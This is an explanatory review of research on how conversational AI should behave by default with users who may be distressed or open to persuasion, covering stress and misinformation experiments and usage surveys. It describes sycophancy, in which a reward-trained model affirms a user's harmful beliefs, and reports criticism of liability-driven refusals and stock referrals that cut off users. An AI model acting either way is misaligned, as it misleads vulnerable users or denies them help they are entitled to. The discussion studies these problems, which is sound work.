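# Safe defaults for conversational AI when users are in distress or open to persuasion

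## Distress, suggestibility and default behaviour explained

A conversational AI, or chatbot, is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose, and people ask them about everything from spreadsheet formulas to the end of a marriage. Some of those people are in distress, meaning any marked emotional suffering, and some are poorly placed to judge the advice they get. Psychologists, suicide-prevention charities, AI companies and lawmakers have all considered how a chatbot should treat these people when nobody has given it special instructions.

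Suppose someone writes to a general-purpose chatbot at one in the morning. They lost their job last week, their rent is due on Friday, and an app has offered them a loan at a high interest rate. They ask whether to take it, and add that they have not slept and just want this to be over. They may be talking about the week or the money trouble, or they may mean that they want to die.

The chatbot has only a few dozen words to go on. A friend would hear the person's voice, and a clinician would ask about their past. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, that earlier suicide attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, but most AI systems have no access to that history. The chatbot still has to reply within seconds. Answering only the loan question treats the last remark as small talk, while asking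 about suicide treats it as a possible warning. If the chatbot refuses to answer, the person will read something into that too. Since many people in different states send the same words, developers in effect have to choose one policy for all of them in advance. That policy is the default, which is what a system does when neither the user nor the operator (a business that builds a product on another company's AI model) has asked for anything else.

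### Stress, hardship and crisis

People often lump together acute stress, hardship and suicidal crisis, and the person with the loan offer may or may not be in any of them. Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental reaction to a threat or demand. Researchers often measure it by heart rate or by cortisol, a hormone the body releases under strain. Hardship is a strain such as debt, unemployment, bereavement or isolation that can last for years, and a person can live with it calmly. Someone in a suicidal crisis is seriously thinking of ending their life or is close to acting on the thought. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider term "mental health crisis" for acute distress or thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which includes many people who have no wish to die.

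Acute stress, financial hardship and suicidal crisis need different replies. Acute stress passes, so advice to sign nothing before morning may help a good deal. Waiting does not help someone who cannot pay the rent, and a sensible budget does not address a wish to die. Hardship and suicidal crisis are connected, since Saltz and Leibowicz list recent stressful events, legal trouble and isolation among the risk factors for suicide. But these experiences are common, and most people who have them never attempt suicide.

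Suicidal risk can also change within a single conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a range from self-harm that relieves emotional pain without any intent to die, through a passive wish to be dead, to active suicidal thoughts, planning and an attempt. People move along this range in both directions, so a judgement that was right at the first message could be wrong by the tenth.

### Distress and openness to persuasion

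Persuasion is communication by a speaker that changes what a listener believes, wants or does. Suggestibility is how readily a listener's memory, beliefs or answers shift to fit information or pressure from others.

Much of the psychology of suggestibility concerns memory. If a colleague wrongly remarks that the manager promised severance pay at the dismissal meeting, the person who lost the job may later remember hearing the promise. This is the misinformation effect, the change in a person's memory of an event after they receive false details about it. It can happen without any argument or intent to deceive. Studies of persuasion more often look at attitudes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured people's views on political issues before and after they talked with a chatbot, and compared the shift with a control group. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025)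 gives the results in percentage points. These are group averages, so they do not show how suggestible any one person is or whether that person was distressed.

Distress does not by itself make a person easy to persuade. Saltz and Leibowicz describe people in crisis who avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalised against their will. These people are hard to persuade to call, even though that is what others most want them to do. Calm people, meanwhile, accept much of what chatbots tell them. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 67% of the adults they surveyed trusted chatbots at least somewhat for health information, and that regular use predicted this trust far better than age, education or politics did.

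Experiments can test whether stress or hardship makes people more suggestible on average. An AI that assumed this link by default would second-guess the decisions of every grieving user and be less careful with a cheerful user who is about to send their savings to a stranger. One possible default for both users is low-influence conduct, which means helping someone decide without steering them, by asking questions, giving options and stating uncertainty.

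A chatbot can also influence users by reinforcing what they already believe. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy, and it comes at least partly from training. Developers collect people's ratings of sample answers, build a "reward model" that predicts those ratings, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that these reward models favour agreeable answers, and that an overly friendly model might affirm dangerous thinking. If the person with the loan offer writes that they are a burden on everyone, a sycophantic reply accepts the premise and consoles them, which may strengthen the belief. A skilled clinician would acknowledge the pain and then gently question the thought.

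Two more terms come from suicide prevention. Safe messaging means speaking about suicide and self-harm in ways that aim to lower risk and encourage people to seek help, for instance by leaving out methods and not attributing a death to a single cause. Crisis referral means pointing a user to a helpline, emergency service or other human help. A chatbot can do either without the other, for example by giving the correct helpline number in a reply that is otherwise unsafely worded.

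Referrals also range widely, from a phone number at the bottom of a refusal to what clinicians call a warm handoff, in which the helper connects the person directly to the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz leave open whether a chatbot can provide a warm handoff. They add that a referral to 988, the US crisis line, does not amount to a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, coping steps and contacts that a clinician and patient draw up together.

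### Where a default comes from

No single setting inside a chatbot fixes its default. The behaviour comes out of training, the system prompt, separate classifiers and the product's interface, and different people often control each. (Saltz and Leibowicz divide the territory into model, product and policy. Their policy layer consists of a company's rules and the human and automated reviews that apply them.)

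A developer first trains a language model on a vast body of text, then fine-tunes it on chosen examples and ratings so that its answers fit the developer's description of how the model should behave. Testers known as red-teamers try to provoke bad answers, which the developer can then train against. The resulting tendencies, including sycophancy, are part of the model itself, so they are present in every product that an operator builds on it.

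The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally does not see. An operator uses it to give the chatbot a job, such as answering questions about bank accounts. If the prompt contains nothing about distress, the model responds to it as it was trained to. A companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend, partner or character, may get its persona from the system prompt, and that persona can conflict with the model's trained behaviour. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a young person whose chatbot has spent months in character as a zany alien. Suddenly switching to a serious tone would be jarring, but crisis support from the alien character might be no better.

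Classifiers are separate models that score messages for one property, such as talk of self-harm. When a score passes a threshold, the software, rather than the main model, responds, for example by showing a banner or blocking an answer. In early 2026, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, Anthropic ran a classifier on Claude that triggered a crisis banner. Google's Gemini redirected users to crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. Meta supplied outside developers with an optional classifier called Llama Guard, so two products built on the same Meta model might treat the same message differently.

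The interface is everything around the text, such as banners, age settings and a menu for tone. Product teams may have goals, such as keeping a conversation going, that conflict with what is safest for the user. Enock and Margetts found that 74.8% of people who use chatbots at least weekly do not typically adjust the tone settings. The question was only about tone, but the result suggests that most users keep the defaults the developer chose, which makes that choice important.

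These layers can contradict one another. A banner with a helpline number may appear above an answer that continues to compare interest rates in a cheerful tone. The layers also fail in different ways in long conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz report OpenAI's finding that its safeguards weaken over a long exchange, and a filter that scores one message at a time cannot detect a gradual decline over fifty messages.

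### Two kinds of error

A default can miss someone at risk, or it can treat someone as at risk who is not.

In the loan example, a miss would mean answering a question about interest rates from a person who is thinking of suicide without pointing them to help. In a worse case, the chatbot would also supply information that it would have withheld had it read the message differently. Misses are most likely when the signs are indirect. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast plain statements of intent with remarks about being a burden or feeling cut off from other people, which are harder to detect. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026), a briefing from the UK suicide-prevention charity, cites research in which chatbots responded better at the low and high ends of the risk range than in the middle, which is where the message at one in the morning belongs.

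Now suppose that the writer only wants the week to end, and gets a helpline number and nothing about the loan. The rent is still due, and they may conclude that mentioning a bad night ends the conversation. Kaveladze and colleagues make this objection forcefully, arguing that some developers have built systems that respond to apparent crises with refusals and stock referrals largely to limit their own liability. They say a teenager opening up for the first time may find a templated referral invalidating and not try again. The teenager is an illustration, and they do not measure how often this happens. They disclose that seven of the fourteen authors worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, during at least part of the writing. Two more work for a company that trains people in suicide-prevention skills, which is close to the kind of help the article recommends.

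Their objection applies to more than false alarms, because a bare referral can also fail a person whom the system has correctly identified. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that cutting off a conversation at such a moment may itself be a harm. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* (2025) surveyed 353 Americans who had used AI for mental health or emotional support, and 74% said they would have someone else to talk to if they lost the chatbot, while 17% said they would have nobody. The margin of error is near seven points, so the 17% figure is rough, but it is well above zero.

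How much a false alarm harms a user depends on the response it triggers. An untroubled user can answer a gentle question in a few seconds. Locking the conversation is far more harmful, and a police visit is worse still, though Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to law enforcement in early 2026. This matters because suicidal crises are rare among the messages a chatbot receives, so even a good detector will raise many false alarms.

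Both errors can also occur with persuasion. A chatbot can steer a person who is in no state to resist, or withhold a straight answer from an adult who asked for one and could have weighed it.

### How many adults use chatbots for emotional support

Estimates run from about one in ten adults to more than one in three, largely because the surveys asked different questions. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) has narrow wording and the lowest figure. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, asked about information as well as advice, which would include looking up the symptoms of depression. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked about advice on any personal matter. The survey in Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) was broader still. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, which sponsored it, lists seven companionship-related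 uses, including amusing oneself. UK figures come from AISI and from Enock and Margetts.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% of adults; 20% of chatbot users |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February to March 2026 | Seeking information or advice about one's mental health from AI in the past year | 16% |
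| YouGov | 1,082 people in the US, April 2026 | Having used AI to "get advice on a personal matter" | 25% |
| Rainie and Husser | 4,031 US adults who use the internet, May 2026 | Any of several emotional or social uses | 27% |
| AISI | 2,028 people in the UK | Using AI for emotional purposes in the past year | 33%; 8% weekly; 4% daily |
| Enock and Margetts | 2,002 UK adults, December 2025 | Using chatbots "for personal and emotional support", such as talking through relationship problems | 31% of weekly users, at least occasionally |

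The British figures look higher, but the samples may explain part of the gap. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. Their 31% is equivalent to about 21% of everyone they surveyed, though this leaves out any cases among people who use chatbots less than weekly. Samaritans quote a higher figure from another charity, Mental Health UK, which found that 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their "mental health or wellbeing". That wording is broad enough to include asking for tips on sleep.

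Younger adults and people with less access to care are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support or help with their mental health. Pew Research Center found that one in five adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had consulted AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, although uninsured adults also tend to be younger. Only 42% of those who had consulted AI said they followed up with a mental health professional.

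*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, which appeared in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking* (Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*), found that 29.3% of 584 adults who already used generative AI had sought emotional support or coping advice from it. Among those in severe distress, 47.0% had done so, and distress was the main predictor of such use. This association does not show whether distress leads people to use chatbots or chatbots add to the distress. Either way, developers should expect people who come to a chatbot for comfort to be more distressed than its users overall.

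## Experiments on stress, hardship and belief in adults

In experiments with adults, a short burst of stress usually left people no more willing to accept false information, and in some experiments it made them less willing, although many people assume that stress makes a person suggestible. This matters for chatbots because a stressed user, such as someone writing about a loan at one in the morning, might accept more of what they are told than they would after a good week. The findings on anxiety are mixed, and research on money trouble has mostly measured reasoning rather than suggestibility. There is better evidence that sleep loss makes people suggestible than that stress does.

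### How psychologists cause stress

Clemens Kirschbaum and colleagues introduced the Trier Social Stress Test in 1993, and laboratories around the world still use it. Participants stand at a microphone in front of a panel for a mock job interview and then a mental arithmetic task. The researchers tell them that a camera is recording. *Inducing stress, experiencing stress* (Wesarg-Menzel and Engert, 2026) attributes the test's effect to the risk of being judged badly and the lack of control over the outcome. Anxiety, heart rate and cortisol usually rise. People's cortisol responses to the test correlate with their responses to ordinary strains such as exams, which is some evidence that the test resembles stress outside the laboratory. But reactions vary a good deal. A few participants have cried or fainted, and one researcher told Wesarg-Menzel and Engert that the test hardly affected military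 veterans.

The Maastricht Acute Stress Test adds physical discomfort. Participants alternate between holding a hand in cold water and quickly subtracting 17 from four-digit numbers, while a supervisor criticises them harshly and a camera appears to film them. People in the control group put their hand in lukewarm water, do an easy counting task and have a polite supervisor. Because the groups otherwise do much the same things, researchers can attribute later differences between them to stress.

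### How psychologists measure suggestibility

Gísli Gudjonsson, a psychologist and former Icelandic detective, created the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale in the 1980s. It measures interrogative suggestibility, which is roughly how far a person accepts what a questioner implies and answers accordingly. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* describes the procedure. An examiner reads a short story aloud. In one version, a woman on holiday in Spain is robbed of her handbag, and in another, a couple save a neighbour's boy from a bicycle accident. The participant repeats everything they can remember and then answers 20 questions. The examiner then tells them they made a number of mistakes, regardless of how well they did, and asks all 20 questions again.

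Fifteen of the questions are leading and five are straightforward, as *A systematic review on the relationship between self-esteem and interrogative suggestibility* explains. The number of leading questions that a participant goes along with in the first round is their Yield 1 score. Shift counts the answers they change after the criticism, and the total score is Yield 1 plus Shift. (A further score, Yield 2, counts the leading questions they accept in the second round.)

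Yield and Shift measure different weaknesses. Suppose an adviser asks the person with the loan offer, "And the lender has agreed to let you pay late?", when the lender has agreed to nothing. Someone prone to Yield would say yes, while someone prone to Shift would correctly say no but change their answer when the adviser replied that they seemed confused.

*How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* (2026) summarises the theory behind the scale, which holds that people are most suggestible when they doubt their own memory, trust the questioner and feel that they ought to know the answer. In *Interrogative Suggestibility*, Bain and Baxter (2000) had an interviewer test 56 people in either a friendly or an abrupt style. The abrupt style produced higher Shift and total scores, so a high score reflects the situation as well as the person.

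Memory researchers more often use the misinformation paradigm. They show people an event, usually on film, later include false details about it in a summary or questionnaire, and then test people's memory of the original event. This measures what people afterwards believe they saw, whereas the Gudjonsson scale measures how they answer under questioning.

### Leading questions under stress

The most direct test of the common claim combines the Trier test with the Gudjonsson scale. Cota (2024) did this with 128 people aged 18 to 26 in a University of Texas dissertation, *Examining the Effects of Acute and Chronic Stress on the Interrogative Suggestibility*. Cota randomly assigned them to the Trier test or a control task, recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, and asked them about stress in their lives. Neither acute nor chronic stress significantly affected suggestibility.

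This result may mean that no effect exists or that the experiment was too small to detect one. If Cota's groups were equal in size, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. It could easily have missed a small effect, but it would probably have shown if a stressful 15 minutes in front of a panel made young adults much easier to influence. The finding on chronic stress is weaker because Cota could not assign people to a stressful year and had to rely on their own accounts.

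### False details and memory

Experiments on the misinformation effect come closer to contradicting the common claim. In *Stress reduces the incorporation of misinformation into an established memory*, Schwabe spread an experiment over three days so that stress could affect only one stage. On the first day, 64 university students watched eight silent film clips. On the second, half of them went through the Trier test, while the others talked about their last holiday and did simple sums. Ten minutes later, when cortisol should have been near its peak, everyone filled in a questionnaire about the clips. Some questions contained false details, such as striped clothing on prisoners who wore grey in the clip. On the third day, the students took a multiple-choice test that offered the correct answer, the false detail and two other wrong answers.

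Both groups chose the false details more often than the other wrong answers, so the misinformation had worked. But the stressed students chose them significantly less often than the control group did. The two groups did equally well on questions about details that the misinformation had not changed. Schwabe proposes that the memory of the false detail competes with the memory of the clip. Stress disrupts the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores new memories of events, so the false detail is stored more weakly and people tend to recall the original.

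Nitschke, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Post-learning stress reduces the misinformation effect*, applied the stress later. Young, healthy participants saw a slideshow and received a misleading account of it, and then half of them underwent a stressful social task. The researchers waited for stress levels to return to normal before testing memory. The stressed group showed a smaller misinformation effect and was better at telling true details from false ones, and the difference remained when participants repeated the test days later.

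In *Blunted Cortisol Response to Acute Pre-learning Stress Prevents Misinformation Effect*, Peters, Zoladz and colleagues (2017) had 84 people hold a hand in ice-cold or warm water for three minutes before watching eight minutes of a Disney film. The next day an interviewer asked about the film and forced participants to make up answers to some of the questions. Many later mistook their made-up answers for scenes from the film. Stress made no significant difference to this misinformation effect overall, but the effect was absent among stressed participants with a blunted cortisol response, meaning that their cortisol had barely risen. The researchers could randomly assign people to the cold water but not to a blunted response, so people with that response may differ from the others in some other way.

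*Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event* (Sharma, Spearing and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for caution about treating a smaller misinformation effect as good news. The researchers showed 243 adults a distressing film of a car crash and asked how strongly they had reacted. Everyone then listened to a spoken summary that repeated some details correctly, got others wrong and left the rest out. When people were asked to recall the film, their odds of being right were about 2.4 times as high for details the summary had left out as for details it had got wrong, and about four times as high for details it had repeated correctly.

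The gap was narrower among more distressed participants, mainly because they were worse at remembering the details that the summary had correctly repeated. They were not clearly better at resisting the false ones. More distressed people therefore seem to have benefited less from accurate reminders. The effect was small, and distress varied naturally rather than being randomly assigned. But it matters for anyone giving information to an upset person, who may also fail to remember a correct phone number or repayment date. More distressed participants were, however, better at working out where a misleading detail had come from.

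### Why timing and cortisol matter

The body responds to a threat in two phases, which Thomas and Wulff (2023) describe in *What the Acute Stress Response Suggests about Memory*. Adrenaline comes first, raising the heart rate and narrowing attention to whatever seems most important. Cortisol follows. It peaks about 20 to 30 minutes after the stress begins, according to *Learning and memory under stress*, a review written with classrooms in mind. As a rough guide, the same review says that stress shortly before or after learning generally helps people remember what they learned, but stress long before learning impairs the memory, and stress just before a test makes recall harder.

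Schwabe's result does not fit this guide neatly, since students who met a false detail soon after the stress should have remembered it well. Thomas and Wulff's account of attention may explain this. In their account, stressed people remember what they focus on and lose much of the rest, which may include a false detail in a question about something else. If so, stress would give less protection against a false claim that is the whole point of a message, such as a warning that the loan offer expires at midnight. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

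The fullest account of the research is *A systematic review of the relationship between emotion and susceptibility to misinformation* (Sharma, Wade and Jobson, 2022). It covers 39 studies that measured adults' passing emotional states and then exposed them to false information. The studies' methods differed too much to combine the results into one estimate. The table gives the review's counts for the states closest to distress, and some studies appear in more than one row.

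| State | Studies | Effect on acceptance of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 5 | Lower in 3, no effect in 1, higher in 1 |
| Anxiety at the time | 7 | Lower in 3, higher in 4 |
| Arousal | 8 | No effect in 5, mixed results in 3 |
| Mood | 10 | No effect in 6, lower in 2, higher in 2 |
| Anger | 3 | Higher in 2, no effect in 1 |

The row for stress looks more favourable than it should. Of its three protective results, only Schwabe's is clear. In the cold-water experiment by Peters and colleagues, stress had no overall effect. In the third, people resisted misinformation better only if they were both stressed and anxious. The experiment by Nitschke and colleagues, which is not among the five, is a second clear case of protection.

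Sharma and colleagues found that stress protected memory only in experiments with a gap of at least a day at some point before the final test, and not in those run in a single session. They suggest that stress changes how memories stabilize, which takes time. The results of Nitschke and colleagues are slightly at odds with this explanation, because their stressed participants already did better on the first test, before the delay of several days.

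Cortisol may also explain some of the disagreement. Misinformation did more harm in only one stress study, which used a traumatic film. Participants whose cortisol rose recalled more false details than those whose cortisol did not, but the difference was gone a week later. Based on this study and the cold-water experiment, the reviewers tentatively propose that moderate stress protects memory while a strong cortisol reaction makes it more vulnerable. Another study found no such difference, and the reviewers ask for replications. If they are right, an average across all stressed people could hide two groups that respond in opposite ways, and a chatbot that receives only text cannot tell which group a user belongs to.

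Many memory researchers doubt the protective effect. Marr, Otgaar and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory*, asked 73 of them whether stress before false information can protect a witness's original memory by keeping the new information out. About 15% agreed and more than half disagreed, while 46% of the 109 laypeople surveyed agreed. Some experts may have rejected only the explanation that stress keeps new information out, and not the protective effect itself. Their scepticism is understandable given how few experiments there are, but those experiments also give little support to the opposite view, that stress makes people more receptive to false information.

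### Stress and beliefs about the world

Experiments on belief may be more relevant to conversations with a chatbot than experiments on memory, because a person can remember a film correctly and still hold false beliefs about vaccines or interest rates. In surveys, people who feel stressed are more likely to endorse conspiracy theories, but this could be because personality or poverty affects both.

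*The effect of acute stress response on conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024) reports an experiment on whether the body's stress response by itself affects belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers recruited 143 medical students at Charles University in the Czech Republic and put about half of them through the Maastricht test, which induces stress. While the stressed group's cortisol was high, the students read invented stories that each had an ordinary explanation and a conspiratorial one, and rated how likely the conspiratorial one was. They then rated existing conspiracy theories. In the final analysis of 115 students, cortisol had risen substantially in the stressed group, but neither kind of belief differed significantly between the groups.

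The estimated effect was close to zero for existing theories, at a tenth of a standard deviation. For the new stories it was about a quarter of a standard deviation, with an uncertainty range from slightly below zero to more than 0.6. The experiment therefore makes a large effect on settled opinions unlikely, but it does not rule out a modest effect on how stressed people interpret something new. The comparison is also weakened because it sets a selected group against an unselected one. To make sure the stress had worked, the researchers dropped 15 stressed students whose cortisol had not risen enough, but they dropped nobody from the control group for this reason.

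Threat seems to change how people respond to bad news. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, started from the finding that people usually take good news about their own future more seriously than bad news. They told 19 volunteers in London that they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic in front of judges at the end of the session. The volunteers expected the speech throughout the task, though it never took place. Another 16 expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge.

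Participants estimated their own risk of 40 unpleasant events, such as burglary and card fraud, saw the average risk for people like them, and later estimated their own risk again. For example, someone who puts their risk of card fraud at 20% and then learns that the average is 35% has received bad news, and their error is 15 percentage points. If they raise their estimate to 30%, they have updated by 10 points. For each person, the researchers correlated the size of the errors with the size of the updates, separately for good and bad news. A correlation near 1 means that the person revised their estimates in proportion to how wrong they had been, and a correlation near 0 means that the size of their errors had little relation to how much they updated.

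Volunteers in the control group had a higher correlation for good news than for bad, which is the usual optimistic bias. The bias disappeared in the threatened group, which took in bad news better than the control group did and good news about equally well. The people whose anxiety and skin conductance had risen most took in bad news best. Changes in cortisol made no detectable difference, though the researchers had usable cortisol samples from only 27 people.

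The same team then sent the task to firefighters in Colorado, and 28 of them completed it on duty, between calls. The more anxious firefighters took more account of bad news. This is rare evidence from outside the laboratory, but the sample was small. The researchers also did not control who was anxious, and they measured anxiety only by asking.

The figures that participants saw were genuine, so a threatened person who took them seriously was reasoning more evenly than a relaxed one. Greater responsiveness to bad news is therefore not evidence of gullibility. But a threatened person might take a false warning just as seriously, which Garrett and colleagues did not test. For example, someone frightened about the rent may be quick to believe a message that says they will be evicted tomorrow unless they act.

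### Anxiety and advice

Stress and anxiety overlap but are not identical. Stress researchers usually track what the body does, while research on state anxiety asks how worried a person feels at the moment. (State anxiety differs from trait anxiety, which is a lasting tendency to worry.)

In the seven studies of state anxiety that Sharma and colleagues reviewed, the link between anxiety and suggestibility depended largely on how suggestibility was measured. All three that used the Gudjonsson scale found that more anxious people were more suggestible. Studies that gave people false details about an event tended to find them less suggestible. This may be because, on the Gudjonsson scale, an examiner tells people directly that they have made mistakes. An anxious person may give way to end the discomfort without believing the new answer. Struggling with the questions could also make people anxious.

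The seventh study, on political beliefs, separated anxiety from anger. Anxious people held stronger false beliefs when the misinformation came from the party they opposed, and angry people did when it came from their own party. These differences disappeared once the experimenters corrected the false information. Anxiety seems here to have made people more open to a source they would normally discount, which could help or harm them depending on the source.

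*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments on how anxiety affects people's use of advice. Anxious people were more likely to seek advice and rely on it than people in a neutral state. Other unpleasant emotions did not have the same effect. The researchers traced the effect of anxiety to lower self-confidence, which made people rely more on someone else's judgement. Anxious people were also worse at telling good advice from bad, and at discounting an adviser who had a conflict of interest.

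If these findings hold, they matter more for chatbots than anything in the research on memory. A worried user who asks whether to take a loan is seeking advice, and would be less able than usual to notice that the advice was poor or that the adviser stood to gain from it. But Gino co-authored the advice experiments, and doubts about the reliability of data in some of Gino's research led other academics to set up Many Co-Authors, a project that asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors where the data in their joint articles had come from. The project has a page for every article Gino co-authored, so its page on the advice experiments is not itself a sign that anything is wrong. It publishes the co-authors' answers without vetting them. For now, the link between anxiety and uncritical advice-taking seems plausible but not firmly established.

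### Money worries, loss of control and lost sleep

Researchers can't ethically make people poor, so they study hardship indirectly. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues asked shoppers in New Jersey to think about paying for a car repair, then tested their reasoning and mental control. Thinking about an expensive repair lowered the scores of poorer shoppers but not of richer ones. The team also tested the same sugarcane farmers in India before and after the harvest, and the farmers did worse before it, when money was short. The researchers argue that money worries take up mental capacity, leaving less for other things.

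Later work has been less consistent. *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (Carvalho, Meier and Wang, 2016) compared low-income Americans shortly before and shortly after payday, and found no difference in how well the two groups did on cognitive tests. O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 experiments on the psychology of scarcity. Some of the original findings held up well and others clearly failed. A person who does worse on a reasoning test is also not necessarily easier to mislead. The experiments with shoppers and farmers had them solve puzzles, but did not test whether they would follow bad advice.

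Loss of control often comes with hardship. In *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) made people feel that they lacked control and found that this made them more likely to see images in random dots and conspiracies in ambiguous stories. Van Elk and Lodder (2018) tried similar methods in a series of experiments and did not find the effect, which they reported in *Experimental Manipulations of Personal Control do Not Increase Illusory Pattern Perception*. The Czech experiment on conspiracy theories fits better with Van Elk and Lodder's result, since the Maastricht test also puts people in a situation they cannot control.

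The evidence on sleep is more worrying. In *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories*, Frenda, Patihis and colleagues (2014) kept some participants awake for a night as part of a misinformation experiment. Those already short of sleep when they saw the original event later accepted more false details about it. Those who saw the event before staying awake did not accept significantly more, so timing matters for sleep as it does for stress.

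In *Sleep Deprivation and False Confessions*, Frenda and colleagues (2016) then looked at behaviour. They repeatedly warned participants not to press the Escape key on a keyboard because it would delete study data. After participants had spent a night in the laboratory, either asleep or awake, the researchers asked them to sign a statement that falsely said they had pressed it. The odds of signing at the first request were 4.5 times higher among those who had stayed awake. Signing a false statement about a keyboard has few consequences, and some may have signed only because they wanted to go home. But a tired person with a contract in front of them is also at risk of signing just to get it over with. The person in the loan example has not slept either, and that is perhaps the detail in their message with the clearest experimental evidence behind it.

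Surveys of fraud victims come closer to the decisions people regret. The US Federal Trade Commission's survey *Consumer Fraud in the United States, 2011* found higher rates of fraud among people who had recently experienced a serious negative event, such as a divorce, a death in the family or the loss of a job. The survey cannot show why. Hardship might impair judgement, but it also gives people more reason to answer an advertisement for debt relief or easy work. Fraudsters may also target such people, so a bereaved person could judge each offer as carefully as ever and still lose money because they receive more dishonest offers.

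### Severe distress, long conversations and real decisions

Researchers deliberately exclude most people in serious distress from stress experiments. Wesarg-Menzel and Engert advise screening volunteers for severe social anxiety and past trauma, and stopping the Trier test if someone becomes severely distressed. This is ethically right, but it means that the participants whose reactions come closest to a crisis are the least likely to appear in the results. Sharma and colleagues report that the samples in their review were mostly healthy undergraduates aged around 20, and that the stress was moderate. They warn that stronger or longer stress may harm memory even if small amounts protect it.

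Marr and colleagues describe research in which active-duty personnel in military training went through a low-stress and a high-stress mock interrogation and later tried to identify their interrogators. They did worse at identifying those from the high-stress sessions. But they had gone without food and sleep for 48 hours, so it is unclear how much of this came from stress. The research also tested face recognition rather than resistance to suggestion.

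Lasting distress may also have different effects from brief distress. The Warwick review mentions a study in which people who avoided thinking about an upsetting film right after watching it accepted less misinformation, while those still avoiding it a week later accepted more. Sharma, Spearing and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one of their memory tests, but it was not statistically significant. Someone who has been unemployed for several months resembles the second group more than the first, though the week after an upsetting film is a poor comparison for months without work.

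Another gap is that people in most of these experiments met the false information only once, in a questionnaire or a recording lasting a few minutes. They could not ask the source a question or come to like it, and it did not adapt to their replies. The Gudjonsson scale does involve a person who pushes back, but only once and from a script. A user may return to the same chatbot every night for weeks, which gives trust time to grow, and the theory behind the scale treats trust in the questioner as a cause of suggestibility.

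Most of the outcomes, such as whether a prisoner wore grey or stripes, also mattered little to the participants. People may guard their beliefs about their own debts or marriage more closely than their memory of a clip, but they may also be more eager to hear a particular answer. To find out, researchers would have to follow decisions such as whether a person takes out a loan or rings a helpline, which none of the stress experiments did.

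## What is known about adolescents

Most participants in the stress experiments were healthy students aged around 20, so the findings may not apply to a 14-year-old who writes to a chatbot after falling out with friends. Studies comparing age groups suggest that young adolescents give other people's opinions more weight than adults do. The difference shrinks during the teenage years, and in some experiments teenagers resisted bad advice at least as well as adults. Hardly anyone has tested whether distress makes teenagers easier to influence.

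### Memory errors at different ages

The misinformation effect usually weakens as children grow up. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2016), in *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions*, collected 29 articles on how it changes with age. Most reported that younger children accepted more false details than older children and adults.

Other memory errors become more common with age. After reading a list such as "tears, sorrow, baby", many people remember seeing the word "cry", which was not on it. Adults make this mistake more often than children, probably because they connect the words by meaning more readily. Otgaar and colleagues suspected that adults might also be more easily misled than children by misinformation that fitted the meaning of an event. They asked adults what they associated with key objects in a robbery and a mail delivery, then filmed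 both scenes with the associated things but without the key objects, which they later used as the false details.

In the first experiment, 11- and 12-year-olds and adults accepted more of the false details than 6- and 7-year-olds did. Three further experiments also found that acceptance rose with age. Someone who understands a situation well may therefore be more likely to accept a false detail that fits it. But the first experiment had only 85 participants and nobody aged 13 to 17, so it provides little evidence about most teenagers. According to *The impact of internal and external influences on memory* (2024), Brittany Rosendaul, I-An Su and Stephen Ceci reviewed both kinds of memory error and concluded that research has not settled how age affects accuracy.

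### Influence from peers and advisers

The clearest evidence that younger people are easier to influence comes from *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* (Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues, 2015). The researchers asked 563 visitors to the Science Museum in London, aged 8 to 59, to rate the risk of everyday situations, such as crossing a street on a red light. They then showed the visitors a rating that supposedly came from a group of teenagers or adults but was random, and asked for a second rating.

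People of all ages tended to move towards the other rating, but younger people moved further. Children aged 8 to 11 closed 33% of the gap between their own rating and the one they saw. The figure was 27% at ages 12 to 14, 18% at 15 to 18, 12% at 19 to 25 and 7% at 26 and over. On these averages, if a 13-year-old and a 40-year-old both rated a situation at 4 out of 10 and then saw a rating of 8, the 13-year-old would move to about 5.1 and the 40-year-old to about 4.3. The 15- to 18-year-olds were closer to young adults than to children, although there were only 52 of them.

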